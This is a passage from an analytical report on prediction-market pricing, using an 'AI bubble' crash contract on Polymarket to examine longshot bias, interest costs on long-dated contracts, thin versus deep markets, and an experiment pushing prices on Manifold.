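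A No result on a single contract would be weak evidence about the true chance on 10 October. The size of Nvidia's fall is somewhat better evidence. Someone who in October gave Nvidia only a 1% chance of halving by New Year would probably have been astonished to see it lose 30% in five weeks, while someone who put the chance at 15% would have been less surprised. The sell-off is therefore slight evidence for the higher estimates, but it can't distinguish 6% from 10%. Part of the fall also came from a scandal unrelated to whether AI spending was paying off, although the contract's rules count such a fall just the same.

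The last available price for the contract is 6 cents, from 10 October, and none has been found for November or early December. Prices from those weeks would be the most useful evidence. A price that stayed at 6 cents after Nvidia had lost 30% would suggest that hardly anyone was watching, while a quick rise would suggest that traders were following the news, even if few of them had traded in September. It isn't obvious which way the price should have moved, though, because the stocks had less far to fall but also less time to do it.

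### What happened to other contracts

Traders did reprice other contracts tied to the same stocks. On 6 October Polymarket's contract on Nvidia being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2026 stood at 89%, according to Wise. By 13 November the contract had fallen to 11%, and Nvidia had dropped to second place, barely ahead of Microsoft.

Polymarket also runs monthly contracts on Nvidia's share price. *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that traders had expected the shares to end October near $224, about 9% above the actual close. The contract on a close above $210 averaged 76.7 cents and paid nothing.

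On 2 November, with the shares at $207.66, these were some of the prices for the new month:

| Event in November | Price of a Yes share |
|---|---|
| Nvidia reaches $240 at any point | 18¢ |
| Nvidia reaches $216 at any point | 70¢ |
| Nvidia falls to $184 at any point | 31.5¢ |
| Nvidia falls to $160 at any point | 7¢ |
| Nvidia ends the month above $200 | 64¢ |

Ten days later the shares closed at $166. The $184 contract had met its condition, and the shares were less than 4% away from meeting the condition of the 7-cent contract, a fall to $160. On 2 November that 7-cent price would have looked much like the 6-cent price for a burst bubble, a remote possibility that very few people were willing to bet on. Traders had traded about $10,100 across all the contracts on prices reached during the month, and $102.50 across those on the closing price.

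Thoelcke also reports that the outcome traders favoured was correct in 78.8% of 467 settled Nvidia contracts, and treats October as a lapse in a good record. That percentage doesn't show whether the prices were accurate unless we also know what the favoured side cost. Calibrated prices would produce a success rate of 78.8% if the favoured side cost 79 cents on average, but the same rate would be very poor if it cost 95 cents. The contracts also aren't independent tests. Several cover the same month at different price levels, so one bad week for Nvidia can make the favoured outcome wrong in a whole group of them.

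Kalshi's contract on the S&P 500 rising above 8,000 during 2026 also fell, from 72 cents on 13 October to 6 cents on 20 November. The business news channel CNBC reported these prices and disclosed that it owns a minority stake in Kalshi and helps it find customers.

The two prices are consistent with the S&P 500's level at the time. Around 10 October the index was at about 7,824 and needed to rise by 2.3% in about eleven weeks. By 20 November it needed to rise by at least 13% in less than six weeks. A trader could work out from figures on any financial website that 72 cents had become far too much to pay. On 4 December, after a partial recovery, the index was still almost 10% short.

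The price of 72 cents was not necessarily a mistake, even though it later fell to 6, because an event with a 72% chance fails to happen more than a quarter of the time. The fall shows that a price on Kalshi can respond to news within weeks when the event is simple and the relevant number is public. That is weak support for the AI-bubble price, because that contract combines six conditions, has a disputed 90-day rule and attracted about $1,000 of trading on a typical summer day.

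Traders were too hopeful about the S&P 500, about Nvidia's October close and about its rank among the world's companies, but all of those bets lost in the same sell-off. They would all have looked like good bets in a different autumn. They are therefore closer to one observation than to three, and are weak evidence that traders were also too hopeful about the AI bubble.

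## How often cheap and long-dated contracts pay out on Kalshi and Polymarket

Hundreds of thousands of contracts have settled on Kalshi and Polymarket, and several groups of researchers have compared what buyers paid with what they got back. This broader record is needed because one contract can't show whether 6 cents was a fair price for a burst AI bubble. On average, cheap shares have usually paid back less than they cost, but the results vary with the exchange, the subject, the time left and the method of averaging. For shares under 10 cents, overall returns range from a loss of more than 60% to a gain of 4%.

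### Cheap shares on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices and outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts that traded between the exchange's launch in 2021 and April 2025. They left out contracts that were open for less than a day, had less than $1,000 of trading or ended with a spread of more than 20 cents. For each remaining contract, they took the last price before trading closed and the price at 24-hour intervals before that, going back ten days. Every trade has a Yes price and a No price, so this gave 313,972 prices, a third of which were 10 cents or less.

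Buyers of those cheap shares lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees, while those who bought shares above 50 cents made a small profit. This pattern, called the favourite-longshot bias, was weaker in the first months of 2025 than before but persisted.

A 60% loss doesn't require a large error in the prices, because shares this cheap magnify small ones. The band from 1 to 10 cents also mixes 1- and 2-cent shares, where this effect is strongest, with shares at 6 or 8 cents, where the same error costs the buyer much less. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the average profit on Yes shares before fees, which give an estimate for each price:

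| Subject | Prices in the sample | Average profit per Yes share, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 156,986 | −1.736 + 0.034 × price |
| Financials | 27,123 | −1.431 + 0.032 × price |
| Economics | 24,405 | −0.978 + 0.034 × price |

At a price of 20 cents, the line for Financials contracts implies a loss of 0.8 cents a share. Economics contracts, such as those on monthly inflation, look slightly better. But the −0.978 estimate has a standard error of 0.972, so the true figure could easily be zero or twice as large. A straight line is also a poor guide to the very cheapest shares, because the line for all subjects gives a 1-cent share a negative value.

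Most of these contracts were near their closing date. For 19,338 of them, the only price came from the closing day, and just 6,754 had traded on each of the previous ten days. The bias was about as large ten days before closing as one day before, but the AI-bubble contract had 82 days left when Polymarket posted its 6%.

### Three averages of the same Polymarket trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, had far more data: 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared the price of each purchase with what the share finally paid, ignoring fees and treating every buyer as if they had held on to the end. In settled contracts, purchases under 10 cents made up 18% of all purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent. They calculated the return on these cheap shares in three ways:

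| What counts equally | Return on shares under 10¢ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each group of related contracts | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Polymarket groups related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. If each contract counts equally, an election with 20 candidates has 20 times the weight of a simple yes-or-no question, and cheap shares tended to do worse in these large groups. If each group counts once, the average loss on cheap shares becomes a gain. Weighting by dollars spent gives most of the weight to the groups where people spent the most on cheap shares, and those groups had the worst returns.

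Cheap shares in Finance contracts lost 2.6% when each contract counted equally (confidence interval −11.5% to +6.2%), so they may not have been overpriced. But they lost 72.4% per dollar spent (confidence interval −93.3% to −51.5%). The typical cheap Finance share was reasonably priced, but people put most of their money into ones that hardly ever paid out.

It isn't clear which of these figures suits the AI-bubble contract. Traders spent about $806 million on 17,159 Finance contracts, an average of $47,000 each. At least $1 million had been traded on the AI-bubble contract by June, so it was comparatively large, and larger contracts have more weight in the per-dollar figure. But the calculation counts only money spent on shares priced below 10 cents, and most of the trading in this contract was probably at higher prices. An AI contract might also belong under Tech, where cheap shares lost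 20.7% per contract and 18.9% per dollar.

Most Polymarket shares priced under 10 cents were also far cheaper than 6 cents, with an average price of 1.17 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe repeated the calculation for shares priced between 2 and 10 cents, which are a better match for a 6-cent contract. These shares lost 4.1% with each contract counted equally and 23.8% per dollar, and neither confidence interval included zero.

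### Subject, time left and size of trade

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used trades on both exchanges up to the end of 2025 to work out how far prices would have to move to match the outcomes. The correction has the form

corrected odds = e^a × (p / (1 − p))^b

where p is the price in dollars and "odds" means the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No. The slope b measures the favourite-longshot bias. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices need no correction. If b is above 1, cheap shares cost too much and expensive ones too little. With a slope of 1.2, for example, a 20-cent price becomes a 16% chance. The intercept a moves all the chances up or down together.

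These are Le's slopes for Kalshi. Finance here includes share indices, interest rates and economic indicators.

| Time left | Finance | Politics | Sports | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 0.96 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 24–48 hours | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 1 week to 1 month | 1.42 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Over 1 month | 1.20 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 |

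Finance prices were roughly right in a contract's final week and too close to 50 cents before that. Trade size made little difference for finance, where the calibration slope was 1.10 for single-share trades and 1.05 for trades of more than 100 shares. Trade size did matter for politics on Kalshi, where the slope rose from 1.19 to 1.74 between the same two groups.

Polymarket had too few Finance contracts for a comparison, 2,648 against Kalshi's 38,058. In the three subjects Le could compare, Polymarket's prices were better calibrated than Kalshi's when more than a month remained, with slopes of 1.08 for politics, 1.34 for sports and 1.07 for crypto. This is mildly encouraging for a Polymarket contract, but the estimates vary a lot. Polymarket's politics slope was 2.08 between two days and a week before closing.

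Contracts on the same event tend to win or lose together, and allowing for this made Le's standard errors roughly 50 times larger. After that correction, about half of the variation between the slopes was estimation error, so the fall from 1.42 to 1.20 in the Finance column may not reflect a real change.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed 21,697 contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Forty-eight hours before the day's peak, cheap shares were overpriced by about 0.9 cents. The error shrank as the peak approached, and between nine and three hours before it, cheap shares were slightly underpriced. Six hours before the peak, shares priced at 75 to 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 cents, whereas the usual bias makes such shares too cheap. Traders had perhaps become overconfident about the temperature they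 expected.

Qiu and Qiu also tested whether anyone could have profited by betting against cheap shares one to two days ahead. In July 2026, 97.8% of these bets on No would have won, but the few losses were so large that the bets would have lost 0.13% overall before fees. Cheap shares were overpriced in the earlier months, but the overpricing was too small or too unsteady to profit from.

### A loss of 60% or a loss of 6%

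The Kalshi and Polymarket results differ partly because the researchers sampled prices at different times. Of the 156,986 Yes prices in the Kalshi study, 46,282 were the last before trading closed. Losses on cheap shares were especially large on the final day, when some people apparently still pay a few cents for an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. The Polymarket study includes purchases made at any time.

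Returns on cheap shares also vary by subject. Sports made up 52% of Polymarket's settled contracts, and cheap sports shares gained 2.4% with each contract counted equally. On the same measure, cheap shares lost money in every other subject, including 14.8% in crypto and 16.3% in politics. Kalshi took few sports bets until January 2025, near the end of the period that Bürgi and colleagues covered. But they got similar results when they excluded the category that contains sports, so sports don't fully explain the difference between the exchanges.

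Fees explain a small part of the gap. Only the Kalshi figure includes them, and Kalshi's fee on a 6-cent share was about 0.4 cents, or 7% of the price.

Neither sample is much like the AI-bubble contract. Sports and crypto account for 87% of the Polymarket contracts in which people bought cheap shares. Even the Finance contracts are mostly about the very near future. In Le's Kalshi data, half of the Finance trades of 11 to 100 shares took place in the last 30 minutes before closing.

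### Why people pay too much for cheap shares

Perhaps people overestimate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built this into a model in which

average belief = true chance + β × (0.5 − true chance)

They found that β had to be about 0.09 to match Kalshi's returns. At that value, traders would on average believe that an event with a true chance of 2% had a 6.3% chance. Their main evidence is that traders who post an offer and wait lost money on cheap shares, though less than traders who accept an offer at once. If traders merely disagreed, and were right on average, those who wait should have profited at the expense of those who don't, above all on cheap shares.

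The Polymarket results fit this account badly. Cheap sports shares weren't overpriced, though a general tendency to overrate small chances should affect them too. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found the largest errors in the middle of the price range, not at the lowest prices, where the tendency should be strongest. Shares at around 35 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, while the error for shares under 10 cents never exceeded 0.53 points.

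Another possible explanation for the overpricing is that buyers know the odds are poor but enjoy the chance of a big win, as with a lottery ticket. Some Polymarket accounts do repeatedly buy cheap shares. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for them supplied 26.6% of the money spent on cheap shares in the following month. But these accounts lost 22.0% and everyone else lost 20.3%, so a small group of enthusiasts doesn't explain the overpricing, though a mild preference for long odds among nearly all buyers still could.

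The buyers might also know less than the sellers. Inexperience can't fully explain their losses, because even the most experienced fifth of Polymarket accounts lost 22% on cheap shares. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) points to a preference for Yes shares. In 41.6 million Kalshi trades, people bought too many Yes shares in contracts that mostly settled as No, and the professional traders who took the other side earned enough from this to cover their losses to better-informed traders. In a crash contract, a preference for Yes is hard to tell apart from a preference for cheap shares, because Yes is the cheap side. The two preferences would have different effects in a contract on a nearly certain event, where No is the cheap side.

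Fees do not seem to be the main cause of the losses on cheap shares. On Kalshi, traders who posted offers paid no fee in this period and still lost money on these shares. On Polymarket, cheap shares in contracts without a fee lost 5.2% on average, with each contract weighted equally.

Whatever the cause of the mispricing, betting against it has not been very attractive. Patient traders on Kalshi who bought shares at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%, and most of the markets were too small to interest a professional investor.

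### The price of an impossible event

Long deadlines can also keep Yes contracts overpriced even when traders judge the odds correctly, because No buyers give up interest on their money while they wait for the payout.

Suppose an event is impossible and its Yes share costs p. A No share then costs 1 − p and is certain to pay $1 after T years. A trader who could earn simple interest at a yearly rate r elsewhere would turn the same money into (1 − p)(1 + rT). Buying No is worthwhile only if this is less than $1, which means that p must be higher than

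1 − 1/(1 + rT)

Below that price, traders who can earn r elsewhere have no reason to push the Yes price down. The table shows this limit for the AI-bubble contract on three dates. The last column is for a trader who expects to make 15% a year elsewhere, perhaps by betting on other contracts.

| Date | Days left | Limit at 4% a year | Limit at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | 407 | 4.3¢ | 14.3¢ |
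| 16 June 2026 | 198 | 2.1¢ | 7.5¢ |
| 10 October 2026 | 82 | 0.9¢ | 3.3¢ |

When trading opened, Yes could have sold for 4.3 cents even if a crash were impossible, because buying No at 95.7 cents would have returned no more than a savings account. On 10 October, with Yes at 6 cents, a trader who was certain that the bubble would not burst could have bought No at 94 cents and made 6.4% in 82 days, or about 28% a year. In June, with Yes at 20.4 cents, the same trader would have earned about 47% a year. Traders' reluctance to tie up money can't explain the October and June prices unless they could have earned extraordinarily high returns elsewhere.

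If the event has a true chance q, the limit becomes 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + rT). With 82 days left and an interest rate of 4%, a true chance of 5.2% could support a price of 6 cents. At an interest rate of 15%, a true chance of 2.8% would be enough.

These figures are for an exchange that pays no interest on the money in an open position. If the exchange does pay interest, r is the rate the trader could earn elsewhere minus the rate the exchange pays, and the limit falls to zero when the two rates are equal. Anyone who uses the formula for a particular Kalshi or Polymarket contract should first check whether the exchange pays interest on it.

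A contract on an impossible event will sell at the 4-cent limit only if somebody wants to buy it at that price. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, showed why the price nevertheless tends to end up too high. In their model, when the price is p, the interest rate is r and T years remain, traders buy Yes only if they think the chance is above p(1 + rT), and buy No only if they think it is below 1 − (1 − p)(1 + rT). For a 6-cent contract with 407 days left and interest at 4%, everyone who puts the chance between 1.8% and 6.3% stays out. Nearly all of them think 6 cents is too much, but they won't buy No because a No share ties up 94 cents, while a Yes share ties up only 6. Because so many potential sellers stay out, the buyers push the price up. For contracts above 50 cents, the same process pushes the price down.

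### The record of long-dated contracts

Page and Clemen tested the idea on Intrade, an early prediction market, with 1,787 contracts that mostly ran for a month or more. Shares at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and shares at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. The gap between price and payout rate was wider when more than 100 days remained, and much wider in politics, where 20-cent shares paid out only 10.9% of the time.

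Two details make this less alarming for a 6-cent share. Prices near zero and $1 were fairly accurate, although the model predicts the worst distortion there. Page and Clemen suggested that traders at these prices may be betting for fun or trying to influence what others think, but didn't consider the question settled. Also, almost all the evidence from beyond 100 days is about sport and politics. Intrade's financial and economic contracts are in a mixed group of 421 that includes contracts on the Oscars and reality television. Contracts in that group lasted 42 days on average and 107 at most.

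Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet the long-range bias persisted. Either too few traders had that much money in their accounts, or traders wanted a higher return than a bank would pay. In the later half of the sample, buying every share priced above 50 cents and selling every share priced below it returned 9.55%, which was too little for a trader who wanted 25% a year.

Newer data partly confirm that prices are less accurate long before a contract closes. Across all subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, Le's average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 with more than a month left. On Polymarket, the result again depends on how the contracts are averaged. Cheap shares bought within a day of the scheduled close lost 10.9% per dollar, and those bought within 30 days lost 29.9%. With each contract counted equally, shares bought within a day lost 13.1% and those bought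 within 30 days gained 2.4%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give no separate figure for shares bought more than a month ahead, which would matter most here.

Such samples also tend to overstate how often long-dated contracts pay Yes. The AI-bubble contract, for example, can pay Yes early but can't pay No until the deadline. If a researcher stops collecting data before then, the sample includes contracts like this one only if the event has already happened, which makes cheap Yes shares look like a better buy than they were. About 12% of the money spent on Polymarket's Finance contracts was in contracts that had not settled when the data ended.

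To check whether early Yes payouts had made losses look smaller, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before their data ended. The loss per dollar grew from 19.3% to 24.4%, as expected if they had. But when each contract counted equally, the average return went from a loss of 6.3% to a gain of 30.7%. Averages of this kind can change a lot with a few winning contracts, because a single 1-cent share that pays off returns 9,900%.

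### What 6 cents has been worth

The table below turns these results into the average payout of a 6-cent Yes share. If prices were calibrated, it would be 6 cents.

| Contracts | Source | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all subjects, last ten days | Bürgi and colleagues | 4.5¢ |
| Kalshi, Financials, last ten days | Bürgi and colleagues | 4.8¢ |
| Kalshi, Economics, last ten days | Bürgi and colleagues | 5.2¢ |
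| Polymarket, shares between 2¢ and 10¢, per contract | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 5.8¢ |
| Polymarket, shares between 2¢ and 10¢, per dollar | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 4.6¢ |
| Polymarket, Finance shares under 10¢, per contract | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 5.8¢ |
| Polymarket, Finance shares under 10¢, per dollar | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | 1.7¢ |
| Kalshi, Finance, 1 week to 1 month left | Le | 2.0¢ |
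| Kalshi, Finance, over 1 month left | Le | 3.6¢ |

The two lowest figures are probably too low for this purpose. The Polymarket rows apply the whole band's percentage loss to 6-cent shares, which is doubtful for the 72.4% loss in Finance because much of the band consists of shares priced at around a cent. The rows based on Le's slopes come from a curve fitted to all prices between 5 and 95 cents, so the many contracts in the middle affect the correction at 6 cents. These rows also set the intercept to zero, but Le's Finance intercepts reached 0.635 in absolute value, and one that large would change the 3.6 cents to 1.9 or 6.5, depending on its sign.

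It would therefore be reasonable to lower the AI-bubble price from 6% to 4% or 5%, but these data don't support lowering it to 1% or 2%. No further cut is needed for tied-up money, because the payout records already include any effect it had. The correction is also probably smaller than the uncertainty about the price itself, since the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was more than 4 cents in early June.

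These results apply to crash contracts only if those behave like other cheap contracts, and the samples provide little evidence on whether they do. The samples' Finance sections contain tens of thousands of contracts, most of them about ordinary movements over hours or days, and none of the studies reports how many were about a crash. The Kalshi data used by Bürgi and colleagues end in April 2025, Le's data in December 2025 and the main Polymarket data in March 2026, so none of them cover the slump of July 2026 or the autumn sell-off. The Polymarket data include at most one version of the AI-bubble contract, the one that expired in December 2025 after about six weeks.

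A long list of crash contracts covering the same few years would add little evidence about how often such contracts pay out, because most of them would pay out together or not at all. It would take about 1,000 unrelated contracts to distinguish a true payout rate of 4.5% from one of 6% with reasonable confidence, and share prices don't crash often enough to supply that many.

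## Whether few traders and little money make prices worse

Most payout records pool thinly and heavily traded contracts, so they can't show whether thin trading makes prices less reliable. Studies that compare the two have found surprisingly little difference in accuracy, and some have found that the thin contracts did better. But thin prices are easier to push to the wrong level, and experiments show that they can stay there for weeks.

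### Why depth could help or hurt

Depth should make prices more accurate because traders can earn more by correcting wrong ones. In the invented order book used earlier, the best offers for Yes shares in a crash contract are 5 and 7 cents. A trader who concludes from research that the true chance is 12% can buy 6,250 shares for $500 and expect a profit of $250. If ten times as many shares were on offer at each price, the same research would be worth $2,500. An analyst whose time costs $1,000 would therefore do the research only for the deeper market.

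The reward is worse for someone who thinks a crash is less likely than the price implies. A trader who puts the true chance at 2% could accept every standing offer to buy Yes, at 5, 4 and 3 cents, but would tie up $10,590 in No shares for an expected profit of $190.

Economists usually trace this argument to a 1985 model by Albert Kyle, in which informed traders bet more when their own trades move the price less. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports strong evidence for the model in real prediction markets. A blog post, *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), argues that informed traders' profits come from people who trade for excitement or as a passive investment, and that some prediction markets work badly because they attract too few of them to cover the informed traders' costs.

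If enough people buy for bad reasons, better-informed traders may not have the money or patience to push the price back. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that a small market without those buyers could then be more accurate. But it also notes that useful information may be scattered among many people, so that only a large crowd can bring it together.

Depth can also slow a correction. An informed trader has to buy up every standing offer at an outdated price before the price can move. If people leave many such offers in place while news is coming out, the price lags behind the news even though the market looks healthy.

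### Thin and deep contracts on TradeSports

Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, tested these arguments on TradeSports, a now-closed Irish exchange. A program recorded the order books about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. Tetlock used one-day contracts on sports matches and share indices such as the Dow Jones, and sorted them by spread, depth and volume.

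The deeper contracts were no better calibrated. Cheap shares were somewhat overpriced relative to expensive ones, and this bias was about as large in heavily traded contracts as in lightly traded ones. Among financial contracts, the size of the bias depended on how liquidity was measured. Those with the greatest depth had almost no bias, but those with spreads under one point on a 100-point scale had a bias of 5 or 6 points.

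Tetlock also measured how far prices moved from 50 towards 0 or 100, since a price near 50 is little help in predicting the outcome. Simply comparing thin and deep markets would be misleading, because traders may withdraw their offers when they expect news. Tetlock therefore looked at changes in depth that came from unrelated events. For example, when TradeSports customers were busy with sport, the exchange's financial contracts became thinner, perhaps because some traders were distracted. The prices of those contracts then moved closer to 0 or 100. Tetlock estimated that a financial contract priced at 75 with a spread of 2 points would have been at 83 with a spread of 4. This is an improvement only if thin prices are as well calibrated as deep ones, as they roughly were in the first test.

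Standing offers seem to have been part of the reason. During an event, traders whose standing offers were accepted after a flurry of trades lost more than 1% on average, apparently because they had not withdrawn the offers as news arrived. Before the event, similar offers earned about 1%, presumably because most of the people accepting them had no special information.

This is good evidence against the idea that thin markets must give bad prices, but it covers only moderately thin markets. Tetlock left out contracts with spreads above 10 points or with less than $100 of trading or depth. The AI-bubble contract's 4.4-cent spread in early June would have been narrow enough to include, and would have fallen in the second-widest of Tetlock's four groups.

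The larger difference is that TradeSports traders could look up the Dow at any moment and work out a fair price. Computer programs placed more than 95% of the orders in the daily Dow contracts, and several traders used software to keep TradeSports prices in line with ordinary financial exchanges. A thin contract can be accurate if its traders can copy a good number from somewhere else. Nobody publishes such a direct number for a burst AI bubble, and it could take months, rather than a few hours, to show that a price was wrong.

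### Newer comparisons on Polymarket

In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) took the 1,000 Polymarket contracts with the most trading between January 2024 and March 2026, and could compare the price a week before settlement with the outcome for 679 of them. They gave each contract an attention score based on its volume, number of trades and number of accounts. The price was off by an average of 8 cents in the top quarter by attention and 18 cents in the rest.

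The measure behind the busy markets' apparent advantage has a flaw. It is the distance between the price and the final payout, which depends mostly on how uncertain the event was. A perfectly priced 50-cent contract is always off by 50 cents. A 6-cent contract is off by 11 cents on average if the event's true chance is 6%, but by only 7 cents if the true chance is 1%, so the overpriced contract gets the better score. The busy contracts may have scored better because their outcomes were clearer a week ahead. Even the less busy contracts were large, with an average volume of nearly $6 million.

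The busy group also had some large misses. A week before the 2024 US election, the contract on Donald Trump winning the popular vote traded at about 28 cents, and it paid. In February 2026, a contract on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, losing power by the end of the month traded at 1.9 cents one week before it paid. Neither result proves that the price was wrong, since about one in fifty contracts priced at 2 cents should pay if prices are calibrated.

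*The Anatomy of Polymarket*, an analysis of the exchange's 2024 election contracts, reports that as volume grew, the effect of a given amount of trading on the price fell more than tenfold and gaps between related prices narrowed. The market had become harder to move and its prices more consistent with each other, but prices in such a market can still imply too low a probability for an event.

Contrary to Mancino and colleagues, Qin and Yang (2026) found in *Polymarket-v1 Database* that, among 1,019 settled contracts, those with wider spreads had smaller forecasting errors. A spread one cent wider was associated with a Brier score (the average squared gap between price and outcome) about 0.04 lower, which is large given that always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Qin and Yang suggest this is because wide spreads keep casual traders out and leave niche contracts to specialists, not because trading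 costs themselves improve forecasts.

This is plausible, but they did not test it by looking at who traded in those contracts. The Brier score also has the same weakness as the simpler measure. A correctly priced 6-cent contract has an expected score of 0.06, and a correctly priced 50-cent contract has one of 0.25. The regression adjusts for a contract's average price, but only with a straight line, which can't fit scores that are low at both ends of the price range and high in the middle.

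Tetlock's calibration test is more useful here than either of the newer comparisons because it compares contracts at similar prices. A modern version would take thousands of Polymarket contracts priced at 5 to 7 cents, sort them by depth and count how many paid out at each level. The closest available evidence is from Le, who found that trade size made little difference to the calibration of Kalshi's finance prices, but that large trades in political contracts were associated with worse calibration.

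### Who sets the price

The number of traders matters less if only a few of them are well informed. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three co-authors, covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, and that these traders tended to react first to news. LeCompte's summary for investors, *Wisdom of a Few?*, adds that skilled traders made up 3.1% of accounts and professional market makers 0.1%, and that together they earned more than 30% of the profits. In later data, 44% of the skilled traders still qualified as skilled, a much higher share than one would expect if the label had been pure luck.

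Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found an even more lopsided split in 588 million Polymarket trades, with the top 1% of profitable accounts taking 76.5% of all profits. About 69% of traders have lost money since 2022, according to The Edge Singapore, which interviewed a co-author. But Akey and colleagues are more doubtful about skill. Accounts that did well one month were only modestly likely to do well the next, and even that might reflect which accounts stayed in the sample. They also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners.

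The winners mostly posted offers and waited, while the losers accepted offers at the going price. On TradeSports, people with standing offers had lost money whenever news was coming out, but perhaps the people who post offers have changed since then. Qin and Yang found that the top 1% of accounts posting offers on Polymarket supplied 84% of the volume on that side. Accounts of that size are probably run by professionals whose software withdraws an offer within seconds. If so, outdated offers should delay prices less than they did twenty years ago, at least in contracts that professionals trade.

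Traders may not bother with many economic contracts. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, a Risk.net analysis, reports that the two exchanges have handled nearly $100 billion in combined trading since they opened, but that their financial and economic contracts have patchy liquidity and trades in them move prices a long way. Large trading firms were still deciding whether to enter. Qin and Yang's estimates also suggest that Polymarket's finance contracts are less liquid than its crypto contracts, with typical spreads of 1.4 cents and 0.7 cents. In a sample of 600 Polymarket contracts, Dubach found that longshots, which trade at low prices, carry a spread premium.

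The trader studies suggest that a thin market can be accurate, depending on whether one or two skilled people are watching it. Suppose that ten people trade a contract on a quiet day and that each has a 3% chance of being skilled. The chance that none of them is skilled is then about 74%. A skilled trader could wait to trade until the price looked badly wrong, but skilled traders also favor markets where they can make more money. If the AI-bubble contract had as many shares in October as in June, its No holders together stood to gain only about $5,000 from being right.

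An outsider also can't easily identify the informed trades. Qin and Yang looked at the first large trade in a contract, on the theory that someone who bets a large amount early probably has information. First trades of $100 or more were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. For trades of $500 or more, the figure was 51.6%.

### Pushing prices at random

Comparisons between thin and deep contracts always leave some doubt, because the events differ as well. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) avoided this problem in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by deliberately changing prices on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency called mana. Users could buy mana with dollars but couldn't cash it out, although during the experiment they could convert their winnings into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. The site also ranks its users, and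 its prices have been well calibrated.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No shares in the second until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Because the bets were random, they contained no information, and well-informed traders should have completely reversed the price changes.

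The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices in the Yes and No groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Most of the first month's correction came in the first week, so a price that hadn't recovered by then tended to recover very slowly.

Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the gap had closed after a week. Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without betting.

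| Feature of the market | Gap closed, markets with more of it | Gap closed, markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |

All five differences favor deeper markets, but only the one for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Recent trading also seems to matter more than total volume, which weakens the case for trusting the price of a contract that did most of its trading in its first six weeks.

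The result for Metaculus fits the explanation that Rasooly and Rozzi prefer, which is that traders learn from the price itself. In their model, a trader's revised belief is

λ × price + (1 − λ) × original belief

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the trader trusts the market. Take someone who privately puts the chance of a crash at 3% and has a λ of 0.5. At a price of 6 cents their revised belief is 4.5%. If a stranger pushes the price to 11 cents, it becomes 7%, although nothing has happened in the world. The trader still thinks 11 cents is too high and will bet against it, but less forcefully than before. If λ is 1 for everyone, the price never comes back. People with a second source such as Metaculus have less reason to rely on the price. By the same logic, a price that newspapers quote as "the odds" may be harder to correct, because more people will have absorbed it.

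Limited budgets have a similar effect. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs. Those traders reversed only about 40% of a 5-point push to the price, because each would risk only a limited amount.

Using small amounts of real money does not seem to stop a push from affecting prices for days, even though real money might motivate people more than play money. For a short time Manifold also ran markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these, with pushes of 4 points. The bets cost them $15.72 on average. Prices moved back somewhat faster than in the play-money experiment, but they were still higher in the Yes group than in the No group on each of the six days recorded for every market. Among markets with recent trading, the two currencies gave similar results,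 though 110 markets are too few to measure the difference well.

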